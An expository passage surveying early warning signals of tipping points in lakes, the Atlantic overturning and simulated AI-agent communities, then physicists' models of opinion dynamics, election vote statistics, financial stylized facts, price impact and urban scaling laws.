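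A fishery manager has one population instead of 46, and its conditions keep changing. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) studied a situation closer to this one in two neighbouring lakes in Michigan. One held 39 adult largemouth bass and was full of small fish that eat plankton. Between 2008 and 2009 the researchers added 42 more bass, which bred and ate the small fish. By August 2010 the food web resembled that of the other lake, where bass already dominated.

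Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, an indicator of algae, every five minutes. In 2009, more than a year before the change was complete, the variance of chlorophyll was at times far higher than in the untouched lake, and its recovery rate fell close to zero. But the food web was already changing by then, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could still have reversed the change. Carpenter and colleagues also point out that they had created ideal conditions, with slow change, frequent measurements and a second lake for comparison.

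### False alarms and missed collapses

The variance depends on σ² as well as *k*, so stronger disturbances raise it even if the system recovers just as quickly. The autocorrelation then stays the same, unless the disturbances become more persistent. Stock markets seem to show this pattern. In 2016 Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues reported that variance rose before major crashes in five American and European indices, but that the markets did not recover more slowly from disturbances. They concluded that the crashes were probably jumps caused by growing disturbances, and warned that rising variance could also give false alarms.

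Recovery also slows before changes that involve no collapse. In the mean-field equation below its threshold, each round multiplies a small imbalance by *K*, so the autocorrelation between rounds approaches 1 as *K* does, even though the majority grows smoothly from zero once *K* passes 1. Kéfi and colleagues (2013) compared ecosystem models with sudden and gradual transitions and found that the same signals preceded both, so the signals do not show whether a coming change will be sudden or gradual.

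Noise can also carry a system across the unstable state long before the fold. This can mislead anyone who tests warning signals on famous past collapses. A system that jumps by chance must first drift a long way in one direction, so the record just before the jump tends to show large, persistent deviations even if *k* never changed. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated such jumps in 2012 and found that the usual statistics often falsely indicated an approaching fold. They called this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, because it treats evidence selected for its outcome as if it came from an ordinary case. Replicated experiments like the one with yeast avoid it. For single records, Boettiger and Hastings proposed comparing explicit models with and without an approaching transition, in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012). This is more efficient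 and makes the assumptions visible, but it loses some of the appeal of a warning that needs no model.

Fast change can cause a collapse even when no stable state vanishes. Researchers call this rate-induced tipping. Suppose that *r* stays constant in the fold equation, but the stable and unstable states both move upwards at speed *v*. The system lags behind them, and its position *x* relative to them changes at the rate *r* − *v* − *x*². If *v* is greater than *r*, the lag keeps growing until the unstable state overtakes the system. When the movement starts suddenly, the system's recovery from small disturbances does not slow down beforehand. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) proposes a method meant to cover both this case and the fold.

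An observer may also miss the warning by measuring the wrong variable. Near a tipping point, only some combination of a system's variables slows down, and the measured variable may barely reflect it. If that combination supplies only a tenth of the measured variance, a fivefold rise in its variance raises the total by just 40%.

### Nine lakes and a trained classifier

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested early warning signals on plankton records from nine lakes, including periods without a transition. They first checked which changes looked like folds. A fold should produce an abrupt shift over time, an abrupt response to gradual environmental change, two separate clusters of values, and a different path back when the environmental change reverses. Only four of the 18 communities of algae or animal plankton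 met these conditions, although other lakes also changed abruptly.

The best method pooled several kinds of plankton and classified 59% of the monthly records and 71% of the yearly ones correctly. The uncertainty ranges of both estimates included 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss, even though O'Brien and colleagues had chosen the data processing most favourable to the signals. The traditional method, which follows one kind of plankton through a sliding window of time, classified only 29% of the yearly records correctly.

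Machine learning can use more of the record than its variance and autocorrelation. In 2021 Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated systems passing through different kinds of transition, so that it could recognise the same patterns in real data. Universality justifies this approach. The network in *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* (2023) was trained only on simulated two-dimensional Ising grids, yet it often outperformed the usual statistics on real and simulated climate data.

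The lakes were a harder test for EWSNet, another classifier of this type. On monthly data it recognised 92% of the records that led to a critical transition, but it also raised an alarm for 80% of those that did not. Applied to the study's 44 records with a transition and 242 without, these rates would produce about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones. Only 17% of the alarms would be correct, barely more than the 15% of all records that led to a transition. A version that used rescaled data missed 88% of the transitions. EWSNet's developers recommend further training on data resembling the target system. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can model a lake well enough to generate such data might learn more from the model itself.

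Later evidence from animals is no more encouraging. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) tested this signal on the collapse of honey bee colonies and found that it did not give actionable warnings.

### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic overturning

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Instruments have measured it continuously only since 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute. The variance and autocorrelation of this record have risen. Assuming that the circulation follows the fold equation and that its control parameter is moving towards the fold at a steady speed, they estimated that it will collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109. The Intergovernmental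 Panel on Climate Change, relying mainly on climate models, had judged a collapse before 2100 very unlikely.

Their own calculations show how little time there is for a warning. With 50 years of data, the rise in variance becomes detectable only about 60 years before the fold. With their fitted values, the average wait for a chance jump falls from about 2,000 years when the fold is 40 years away to only 47 years when it is 20 years away, and from then on the date of the fold no longer predicts the date of the collapse.

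Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, argue that nobody can reliably extrapolate a tipping date from historical data. Extrapolation assumes a steady approach to the fold, a temperature record may not represent the whole circulation, and the number of measurements has changed greatly since the nineteenth century. Filling the gaps in early records can also change the variance. Allowing for these uncertainties, they obtained collapse dates from 2050 to 8065. They still regard the statistics as useful evidence that part of the climate has become less stable.

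*Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found signals up to 250 years before a simulated collapse in a full climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) found that the standard statistics for its simulated collapse depended on which period was analysed. It proposes instead monitoring the fresh water that the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary, and estimates of this quantity suggest that the circulation is heading for a collapse. Because this warning relies on knowledge of the ocean, it is more reliable but less general. The question remains open, and *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (2026) sets the warning signs against newly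 identified mechanisms that should stabilise the circulation.

### Groups of AI agents

A few researchers have looked for similar signs in AI systems. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates communities of language-model agents that share factories, exchange gifts and attack one another, and that disappear when they run out of resources. Prompting half of the agents to reject a value such as benevolence changed how easily the community died out. The researchers estimated a stable population size and a smaller, unstable one below which the community collapses, and they measured day-to-day autocorrelation in the runs that survived.

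| Value removed | Gap between stable and unstable sizes (agents) | Autocorrelation | Implied recovery time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 142 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 90 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 66 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 23 |

The order matches the theory, which predicts that communities with a smaller gap recover more slowly. The last column, which follows from the formula for autocorrelation, is a reason for caution, because the simulations ran for only 50 or 100 days. Most of the communities could hardly have settled in that time, so the autocorrelation may partly reflect slow growth or decline towards the stable size. Zhang and colleagues also compared communities under fixed conditions and did not follow one community towards a collapse to check whether the signal came first.

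Other studies concern single systems instead of populations. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) examined 805 snapshots of AI agents' stored memories and found that crowding of similar memories did not reliably precede a decline in performance. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) includes data on language models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output, in which the indicators moved as the collapse began, not before it.

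Nobody appears to have published a test of whether these signals give advance warning in a population of language-model agents. Such a test would be much easier than one on a lake, at least for groups that can settle on either of two majorities. An experimenter could run hundreds of copies of a group, slowly strengthen the push against the majority in half of them, leave the rest alone, and count both correct and false alarms.

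## Do human opinions, votes and conventions follow few-parameter laws?

A group of people can also end up with a majority for either of two options, and physicists have proposed dozens of simple rules for how this happens. Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007) reviewed these rules in *Statistical physics of social dynamics* and defended their simplicity by appealing to universality. If they are right, a model of voters can be useful without describing individual voters accurately. Election results and experiments with small groups offer some tests of this argument.

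### Four rules for changing one's mind

In the voter model, a person picks a random neighbour and adopts that neighbour's opinion. Chance alone moves the average opinion, so if 55% of a population start with opinion A, there is a 55% chance that everyone ends up with A and a 45% chance that everyone ends up with B. When anyone can copy anyone else, 1,000 people who start evenly split take about 690 rounds on average to agree.

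Serge Galam proposed majority rule in 2002 as a model of public debates. People meet in random groups, and everyone in a group adopts its majority opinion. In groups of three, an opinion with share *p* wins if all three members or exactly two hold it, so its share becomes *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³ after each round. An initial 55% grows to 57%, 61%, 66%, 74%, 83%, 92% and 98%, so in a large population the initial majority almost always wins, and quickly. With groups of four, an opinion that wins every tie can take over from a starting share of just over 23%.

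Bounded-confidence models treat an opinion as a number between 0 and 1, and people influence each other only if their opinions are close enough. In a version by Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues, two people who meet move towards each other if they differ by less than a fixed tolerance. The population ends up in roughly 1/(2 × tolerance) camps, so a tolerance of 0.25 gives two camps. Everyone agrees if the tolerance exceeds 0.5. Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause instead let each person adopt the average of all opinions within the tolerance of their own. In their version, a tolerance of about 0.2 is enough for consensus if everyone is in contact with everyone else.

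The naming game is a model of conventions, such as what to call an object. Each person keeps a list of names, and a speaker says a random name from their list. If the listener already has that name, both people discard all their other names. Otherwise, the listener adds it to their list.

### What puts a rule in the voter class

On a square grid, both the voter model and majority-following produce patches of agreement. Under majority rule, a person at the tip of a bulge has mostly opponents for neighbours and switches, so bulges flatten and small patches shrink. Physicists call this effect surface tension. In the voter model, either of two disagreeing neighbours is equally likely to copy the other, so neither side gains ground on average, whatever the shape of the boundary. Patches develop ragged edges, and disagreement fades very slowly, from about 21% of neighbouring pairs after 100 rounds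 to 13% after 10,000. With surface tension, the share would fall tenfold over the same period.

*Critical Coarsening without Surface Tension* (Dornic, Chaté and colleagues, 2001) examined which changes to the rule preserve this behaviour. In a simple family of rules, people never switch if all four neighbours agree with them, and they switch with some fixed probability if exactly one neighbour disagrees. Surface tension drives the population towards agreement if this probability is below one quarter, and both opinions persist everywhere if it is above. The voter model has a probability of exactly one quarter, so it sits at the transition. The paper's data fit an order-parameter exponent of 0, a susceptibility exponent of 1 and a correlation-length exponent of 1/2 (measured as 0.45 ± 0.07).

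Other researchers added features that real people have to the voter model. *Effective surface-tension in the noise-reduced voter model* gives each person a memory, so they switch only after several encounters with the other opinion. *Algebraic coarsening in voter models with intermediate states* (2008) lets people pass through an undecided state, like someone in the naming game who knows two names.

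| Change to the voter model on a square grid | Large-scale behaviour |
|---|---|
| The rule favours neither opinion, or keeps the average constant, or both | Voter class at the transition |
| The rule does neither | At the transition, the class of the contact process, called directed percolation |
| People sometimes switch although all their neighbours agree with them | Patches grow only to a limited size |
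| People remember earlier encounters | Surface tension, as in an Ising magnet |
| People can be undecided | Surface tension, as in an Ising magnet |

Many different rules therefore share a universality class, as the argument from universality requires. But memory and indecision move a population out of the voter class, even though its dimension and the symmetry between the two opinions stay the same. *Coarsening phenomena* (2014) likewise uses the voter model to show that symmetry alone does not determine large-scale dynamics.

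### How votes divide among a party's candidates

In *Scaling and universality in proportional elections* (2007), Fortunato and Castellano studied elections with open lists, where voters choose a party and also decide which of its candidates take its seats. They divided each candidate's votes by the average for the party's list in that district, which removes the effect of the party's own popularity. The distribution of this ratio was nearly the same in five elections, three in Italy between 1958 and 1987, one in Poland in 2005 and one in Finland in 2003.

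This common curve is log-normal, with a variance of 1.08 for the logarithm of the votes. The average must be 1, so the variance is the only free parameter. Under this curve, half of all candidates receive less than 58% of their list's average, about 30% receive more than the average, and 2% receive more than five times the average.

In *Universality in voting behavior* (2012), Chatterjee, Mitrović and Fortunato repeated the analysis for 15 countries and found that the curve depends on the election rules.

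| Countries | Election rules | Distribution of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, Poland, Finland, Denmark, Estonia after 2002 | Open lists, and the candidates with the most votes take the party's seats | The common curve |
| Slovenia, Greece, Switzerland | Open lists with special provisions, such as two votes for one candidate | A sharp peak at the list's average |
| Brazil, Uruguay | Very large districts and compulsory voting in Brazil, votes for sub-lists in Uruguay | A steady decline without a peak |
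| Netherlands | The party's ranking almost always decides who is elected | Roughly a power law |

Estonia provides the best evidence that the rules matter. Its distribution differed from the common curve until the country adopted open lists in 2002, and matched it afterwards. Even the first five countries match only approximately. Chatterjee and colleagues report that every difference between the distributions was statistically significant, and the Polish distributions have a consistent bump at about five times the average.

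We can infer little from the common curve about how voters influence each other, because a log-normal distribution arises whenever many independent factors multiply, just as a bell curve arises when they add. Fortunato and Castellano explained the curve with a three-parameter model in which candidates persuade their acquaintances, who persuade others in turn. *On the Power-Law Tails of Vote Distributions in Proportional Elections* (2016) finds that the model violates the scaling it was meant to explain.

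Several mechanisms can fit the same data. For the votes Brazilian candidates received, Castellano and colleagues list random multiplication, the spread of opinions through a random network, and a model in which pairs of people who agree persuade their neighbours. In the last model, everyone eventually votes for the same candidate, so it fits the data only if the researcher stops the simulation at a well-chosen moment.

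### Counties that influence each other

In *Is the Voter Model a model for voters?* (2013), Fernández-Gracia, Suchecki and colleagues tested the voter model on American presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. In their version, people copy the opinion of someone from their home county half of the time and someone from the county where they work the other half. The numbers of commuters between counties come from census data. Random noise represents all other influences on opinion, including the media.

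The researchers adjusted the strength of the noise until the spread of vote shares across counties matched the observed standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Without further adjustment, the model also reproduced how the similarity between counties declines with the logarithm of distance. They then started a simulation from the 2000 results and compared its output with the 2004 results. For 80% of counties, the predicted deviation from the national average was between 0.6 and 1.5 times the observed one. For congressional districts, the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.1.

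These results are better evidence of mutual influence than the candidates' votes, because they involve geography as well as the shape of a distribution. But they don't show that people copy each other as the voter model assumes, because on a large scale that model reduces to noisy diffusion, as do other models of elections. The 2004 forecast started from the real results of 2000 and ran only ten rounds of copying, so it needs comparing with a forecast that simply repeats the 2000 results. The model's forecast also leaves out the national average, so it cannot predict who wins.

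### Margins of victory without any influence

Pal, Kumar and Santhanam (2024), in *Universal Statistics of Competition in Democratic Elections*, left out influence altogether. In their random voting model, three candidates stand in each constituency, and each receives a random weight between 0 and 1. Voters then choose independently, with probabilities proportional to the weights. If μ is the winner's lead over the runner-up as a fraction of all votes, its probability density in large constituencies is

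(1 − μ)(5 + 7μ) / ((1 + μ)²(1 + 2μ)²).

The predicted average lead is 20%, with no parameters to fit. About 22% of contests should have a lead of less than a quarter of the average. Pal and colleagues compared the predicted curve with elections in 34 countries, after dividing each country's leads by their average. This tests the curve's shape but not the predicted average of 20%. In 32 countries the data followed the curve, with some scatter. The exceptions were Belarus from 2004 to 2019 and Ethiopia in 2010, where investigations had already raised doubts about the elections. The researchers suggest using such deviations as a first sign of fraud, although unusual election rules might also cause them.

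*Voter Turnouts Govern Key Electoral Statistics* (Pal, Kumar and Santhanam, 2025) uses data from Indian elections at scales from polling booths with about a thousand voters to parliamentary constituencies with about a million. Given the turnouts, the model correctly predicted the distributions of winners' and runners-up's votes at each scale, with two effective candidates at booths and three elsewhere. When the margins in numbers of votes were divided by their average, their distributions also fell on one curve at all scales in India, but not for American counties and congressional districts. Pal and colleagues attribute the Indian result to the similar distributions of turnout at different scales, so it reflects how electoral units vary in size rather than how people decide.

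A model that fits at every scale can still be wrong about individuals. If the weights of two candidates were random and independent in every booth, the average lead in a booth would be 39%. In a constituency of 1,000 booths, the booths' preferences would mostly cancel out, and the average lead would be about 1%. Real constituencies are rarely this close, because nearby booths tend to lean the same way. The random voting model fits constituencies only because the researchers draw new weights for them instead of adding up the booths. It leaves out the similarity between neighbours, which Fernández-Gracia and colleagues measured.

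### How large a minority can change a convention

Suppose that everyone in a large population uses one name, and a minority starts using another and never gives it up. Jierui Xie and colleagues calculated in 2011 how large this minority must be in the naming game. If *s*² is the share of people who know only the old name, the numbers entering and leaving each group balance when the committed share equals

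2(1 − *s*)(*s*² + *s* − 1) / (1 + *s*).

The largest value of this expression is 0.098, reached when 65% of people still know only the old name. If the committed minority is smaller than this, the old name survives. A larger minority pushes the population past a fold, like the one in the yeast experiment, and the new name takes over. In a finite population, the new name can also take over by chance below this threshold, but *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game* (2014) reports that the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of people.

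The 10% threshold depends on the population. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), it lies between 10% and 40% if people differ in how committed they are. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) finds that a smaller minority is enough if the other people hold more diverse opinions.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether groups of people change a convention once a minority opposing it reaches a threshold size. The experiment had 194 participants in ten groups, according to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024). Participants played online and earned money for agreeing on a name for a face. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates making up between 15% and 35% of the group pushed for a different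 one. Groups kept the old name when the minority was small, but switched once it reached about a quarter of the group.

The experiment is good evidence that a threshold exists, because the researchers controlled the size of the minority and assigned participants to groups at random. But it locates the threshold only roughly, because there were only ten groups, and in a group of 20, adding or removing one confederate changes the minority's share by five percentage points.

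People need more persuasion than the naming game suggests, possibly because they remember more. Suppose everyone meets random partners and uses whichever name was more common in their last few meetings. If they remember three meetings, a committed minority of about 11% is enough to change the convention in a large population. If they remember twelve, it takes about 24%. The threshold therefore depends on how much individuals remember, and anyone who wants to use it needs to measure either their memory or the threshold itself. The same will be true of language-model agents, which researchers have also tested in the naming game.

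### Is it enough to get the relevant features right?

Social scientists have criticised this field for producing many models and few tests. Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Social Influence*, conclude that such models still cannot reliably explain or predict how opinions change in a particular real situation. Many models can produce polarisation or consensus, so observing either one doesn't show which model is right. Flache and colleagues also warn that small, seemingly harmless changes in assumptions can greatly alter the results. For example, the two versions of bounded confidence require very different tolerances to reach consensus.

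A recent test supports the criticism. *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (2026) fitted several models to the first years of a data set and used them to predict later years. The models did well on simulated data but failed on real data. Most of them learned to "freeze", predicting next year's opinions by copying this year's.

Castellano and colleagues answer the charge that physicists' models are oversimplified by arguing that, in most situations, the qualitative properties of large-scale behaviour, and even some quantitative ones, do not depend on the details of individual behaviour. They admit that physicists have done too little to check these models against data, and *Opinion dynamics* (2025) still finds data sparse compared with the number of models.

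The evidence supports only part of this reply. Many versions of the voter model behave alike, and the distribution of candidates' votes in Italy persisted through decades of political change. But the features that mattered in elections were rules such as open lists, and researchers found them by comparing countries, not by deriving them from a renormalization flow. The reply also doesn't cover the numbers that campaigners and forecasters usually want, such as the national vote share or the size of the minority that can overturn a convention.

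In 2005, Quentin Michard and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud provided what may be the physicists' best case. They treated people as Ising units with different preferences, who respond to each other and to slowly changing public information. When such a population changes its behaviour suddenly, the model predicts that the peak speed of change is proportional to the duration of the change raised to the power −2/3. If one country's change takes an eighth as long as another's, it should be four times as fast at its peak, rather than the eight times expected if the two changes had the same size and shape. Castellano and colleagues report that falling birth rates and the spread of mobile phones in European countries fit the prediction, as does the way applause dies down. The theory gave the exponent in advance, as it does for magnets. It does not predict when a population will start to change, because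 that depends on people's preferences and how strongly they influence one another.

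## Do the shared statistics of markets and cities amount to universality?

Michard and Bouchaud's theory of sudden changes in behaviour gave researchers an exponent to look for in data. In finance and urban research, the data came first. Researchers noticed that the prices of very different assets fluctuate in similar ways, and that wages, patents and road surface grow as powers of a city's population. Some of them concluded that markets and cities have universal laws like those of magnets, although nobody had calculated a renormalization flow for either.

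### Eleven facts about prices

The return on an asset is the proportional change in its price over some interval, and its volatility is the typical size of these changes. In *Empirical properties of asset returns*, Cont (2001) listed 11 properties that returns seemed to share across many markets. Economists call such properties stylized facts.

| Stylized fact | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Absence of autocorrelations | One return does not help to predict the next, except within about 20 minutes |
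| Heavy tails | Very large returns are much more common than under a bell curve, and become rarer roughly as a power of their size, with an exponent between 2 and 5 |
| Gain/loss asymmetry | Prices fall sharply more often than they rise sharply |
| Aggregational Gaussianity | Over longer intervals, returns come closer to a bell curve |
| Intermittency | Returns vary in irregular bursts, whatever the interval |
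| Volatility clustering | Volatile periods tend to follow one another for several days |
| Conditional heavy tails | Tails remain heavy, though less so, after a correction for volatility clustering |
| Slow decay of autocorrelation in absolute returns | The correlation between the sizes of two returns falls as the time between them raised to a power between −0.2 and −0.4 |
| Leverage effect | Volatility tends to be higher when returns are negative |
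| Volume/volatility correlation | Prices change more when people trade more |
| Asymmetry in timescales | Volatility over long intervals predicts volatility over short ones better than the reverse |

Most of these facts are qualitative, and the two exponents are given as ranges. Cont acknowledged that such facts may not be precise enough to distinguish between models, but he thought any realistic model should reproduce them.

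He assembled the list from studies of different assets, so it was unclear whether any one stock has all 11 properties. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets*, tested the whole list on the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index, using every reported trade over 103 trading days in 2018 and 2019. They found clear support for eight facts and none for the other three. The eight persisted even though the typical gap between trades in Dow stocks had fallen from 23 seconds in the 1990s to 0.0007 seconds in the new data.

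The result also complicates the usual way of judging market models. A model by Katahira and colleagues reproduces 10 of the 11 facts, so it must reproduce at least two that the Dow stocks did not show.

### Why a move twice as large is about eight times rarer

In 1998 Gopikrishnan and colleagues proposed a more exact version of the second fact, a "universal cubic law" in which the probability of a return larger than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*³. Doubling *x* therefore makes such a return about eight times rarer. If a share price moves by more than 5% on eight days in ten years, it should move by more than 10% on about one day.

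If daily market moves followed a bell curve, one of more than five standard deviations would occur about once in 7,000 years of trading. Lux (2008), in *Stochastic Behavioral Asset Pricing Models and the Stylized Facts*, shows that real markets produce such moves regularly. He finds that the cubic law is close to the data for several stock indices but fits some better than others. Cont's range of exponents is much wider. With an exponent of 2, a move twice as large is four times rarer, and with an exponent of 5 it is 32 times rarer. For comparison, the order-parameter exponents of simple fluids and iron fluoride differ by less than 1%.

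The tail exponent of returns also differs from critical exponents, which describe what remains after repeated coarse-graining. One can coarse-grain returns by adding them up over longer intervals. In 1963 Benoit Mandelbrot and Eugene Fama proposed that returns follow a Lévy stable distribution, which keeps its shape when independent returns are added and so is a fixed point of this procedure. But these distributions have tail exponents below 2, and Lux reports that they greatly overestimate the frequency of large returns.

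An exponent of 3 implies a finite variance, so sums of independent returns approach a bell curve. In a sum of 100 returns, the power law survives only in the far tail, where a move of a given number of standard deviations is ten times rarer than for a single return. Volatility clustering slows this convergence in real markets, but returns still move towards the bell curve, which is the fourth of Cont's facts. The cubic law therefore describes returns over short intervals and fades over longer ones.

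### Different traders, similar prices

Lux argues that scaling laws in markets should be independent of microscopic details, so economists can study a few plausible rules of behaviour instead of modelling individual decisions accurately. *Scaling and Criticality in a Stochastic Multi-Agent Model of a Financial Market* (Lux and Marchesi, 1999) gives an example with three kinds of trader. Fundamentalists buy when the price is below what they think the asset is worth and sell when it is above. Optimists always buy, and pessimists always sell. Traders switch between the groups depending on recent price changes, the opinions of others and which strategy has been more profitable. The price rises when there is more buying than selling.

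When many traders follow opinions and trends, the price becomes unstable and swings far from the asset's underlying value. This makes the fundamentalist strategy profitable, so traders switch to it and the market calms down. The simulated returns have a tail exponent of about 2.6, and the correlation between their sizes falls roughly as the time between them raised to the power −0.3. Both exponents are within Cont's ranges. Lux and Marchesi assumed that news about the underlying value follows a normal distribution, so the heavy tails come from the traders' interactions.

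Other models leave out opinions. Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy or sell at stated prices. The price moves when incoming orders use up all the offers at the best price. In 2005 Doyne Farmer and colleagues used London data to test a "zero-intelligence" model, in which traders place and cancel orders at random.

Szabolcs Mike and Farmer made the simulated orders a little more realistic in 2008. They measured how traders of one stock, AstraZeneca, placed and cancelled orders, and gave the simulated orders the same statistics, including the tendency of buy orders to follow other buy orders. The simulated traders had no forecasts or strategies. The model reproduced the heavy tails of London stocks with low volatility and small price steps, but it did poorly for other stocks. Its volatility also stayed correlated for a much shorter time than real volatility does.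 Gao-Feng Gu and Wei-Xing Zhou fixed the volatility problem in 2009 by also giving the prices of incoming orders a long memory.

Heavy tails and volatility clustering thus arise both from traders who copy one another and from traders who do not reason at all. They also appear near a phase transition in the minority game, a model of competing traders. Universality would explain this by making the traders' psychology an irrelevant detail, but the models share mainly qualitative features, not the values of their exponents. Mike and Farmer concluded that the tail exponent varies from stock to stock. Universality should also become clearer in larger systems, whereas models like Lux and Marchesi's often lose their heavy tails as the number of traders grows, because individual changes of mind average out. Simone Alfarano and Mishael Milaković analysed this problem in 2009.

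Even a random model with no traders can produce the cubic law. For each day, three random numbers are drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and treated as the coordinates of a point in space. The day's volatility is 1 divided by the point's distance from the origin, and the day's return is drawn from a bell curve with that volatility. The volatility exceeds a large value *x* only if the point lies within 1/*x* of the origin, which has a probability proportional to the volume of a ball of that radius, and so to 1/*x*³. The returns therefore have a tail exponent of exactly 3.

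This recipe doesn't explain why volatility varies, but it shows that a tail exponent of 3 is not evidence that traders influence one another. The same problem arose with simulated neurons that shared hidden inputs. Most stylized facts are too easy to reproduce to identify a mechanism, so the fact that very different models reproduce them is weak evidence of universality.

### How far a large order moves the price

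The evidence is stronger for price impact, the amount by which a trader's own order moves the price. An investor who wants to buy many shares usually splits the purchase into a series of smaller orders. According to the square-root law, the average effect of the whole series is

price change / daily volatility = *c* × √(shares bought / shares traded per day).

An investor who buys four times as many shares therefore moves the price only twice as far. If *c* is 0.84 and the daily volatility is 2%, buying 1% of a day's volume raises the price by about 0.17%, and buying 4% raises it by about 0.34%.

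Physicists have long disagreed about whether the exponent is exactly one half for every stock or depends on the details of each market. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, addressed this with records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, including which account placed it. They treated each unbroken run of purchases or sales by one trader as a single large order, and kept only stocks with more than 100,000 of these. They counted a stock twice if it qualified both before and after a change to the trading system in 2015, which gave 2,299 measurements in total.

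The exponents averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Sato and Kanazawa also simulated prices that followed the square-root law exactly and measured them in the same way. The simulated exponents averaged 0.489 too, so the shortfall from 0.5 came from the method, and the corrected average is 0.500 ± 0.002. Their standard deviation was 0.062, so limited data account for most of the spread between real stocks. The remaining spread is consistent with real differences of about 0.03.

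Sato and Kanazawa also measured the exponent for 1,293 individual traders and found an average of 0.493. This result is less conclusive than it looks because the corresponding simulations gave 0.521, and the correction used for stocks would lower the traders' average to about 0.47.

The Tokyo data also helped narrow down the possible mechanisms. Two well-known models, one by Xavier Gabaix and colleagues and one by Farmer and colleagues, predict that the impact exponent equals another exponent minus 1. That other exponent describes how quickly large orders become rarer with size in Gabaix's model, and how quickly long series of small orders become rarer with length in Farmer's. Both are typically about 1.5, so both models correctly predict an average impact exponent of one half. But they also predict an impact exponent of 0.7 for a stock whose other exponent is 1.7. Sato and Kanazawa found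 no correlation across stocks between the impact exponent and either of the others, and rejected both models.

In one surviving explanation, the number of shares people would be willing to sell at a given price increases in proportion to how far that price is above the current one. A buyer would then have to buy four times as many shares to push the price twice as far, whatever the stock. Sato and Kanazawa have not yet tested this mechanism directly.

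The constant *c* averages 0.84 but is not universal. It varies between stocks, much as fluids with the same exponents have different amplitudes. The Tokyo study covers only one exchange, although smaller studies have found exponents near one half in many countries. Some of the measured price change might have happened without the order, because investors tend to buy when they have reason to expect a rise.

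### Cities as powers of their population

Many properties of cities seem to follow a simple formula,

*Y* = *cN*^*b*,

where *N* is the population, *Y* is a total such as wages or road surface, and *c* and *b* are constants. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, estimated *b* for about two dozen quantities by comparing cities within the same country or region.

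| Quantity | Exponent *b* | Change per person in a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, United States | 1.27 | 21% more |
| Total wages, United States | 1.12 | 9% more |
| Total housing, United States | 1.00 | No change |
| Length of electrical cables, Germany | 0.87 | 9% less |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 11% less |

Researchers often summarise these results as an exponent near 1.15 for social and economic output and near 0.85 for infrastructure. With an exponent of 1.15, a city with twice the population produces about 2.22 times as much (2^1.15), or about 11% more per person. Bettencourt and colleagues wrote that the exponents "fall into distinct universality classes", one each for social output, individual needs and infrastructure.

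This is a looser idea of universality than the one in physics. The 95% range for the exponent is 1.25 to 1.29 for patents and 1.09 to 1.13 for wages, so a physicist would not put them in the same class. Bettencourt and colleagues noted that cities have no equivalent of the exponents in biology, which cluster around multiples of one quarter.

They also used the exponent to describe how a single city grows over time. If a city spends its output on maintaining its residents and adding new ones, and output grows faster than population, the growth equation gives an infinite population in a finite time. They inferred that cities need major innovations at ever shorter intervals to avoid stagnation or collapse. This inference assumes that a growing city follows the same curve that fits many cities in a single year.

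### Deriving the urban exponents

Bettencourt (2013), in *The Origins of Scaling in Cities*, derived exponents from assumptions about how people move and meet. The argument takes four steps:

1. Social output is proportional to the number of encounters. If *N* people live in an area *A*, each person meets others at a rate proportional to the density, *N*/*A*, so total output is proportional to *N*²/*A*.
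2. Everyone can afford to reach any part of the city. The cost of a trip across it is proportional to its diameter, √*A*, and output per person is proportional to *N*/*A*. Setting these equal makes *A* proportional to *N*^(2/3).
3. Roads and other networks grow gradually as people arrive. Each person needs a length of network about equal to the distance between neighbours, √(*A*/*N*). The area of the whole network is therefore proportional to *N* × √(*A*/*N*), which is *N*^(5/6).
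4. People meet in the space that the network provides, not across the whole area of the city. Replacing *A* in the first step with the network's area makes output proportional to *N*²/*N*^(5/6), which is *N*^(7/6).

Bettencourt also assumes that the effort people put into social life has a limit, so the constants in these formulas do not grow with the city. The predicted exponents are then 5/6 (0.83) for infrastructure and 7/6 (1.17) for output.

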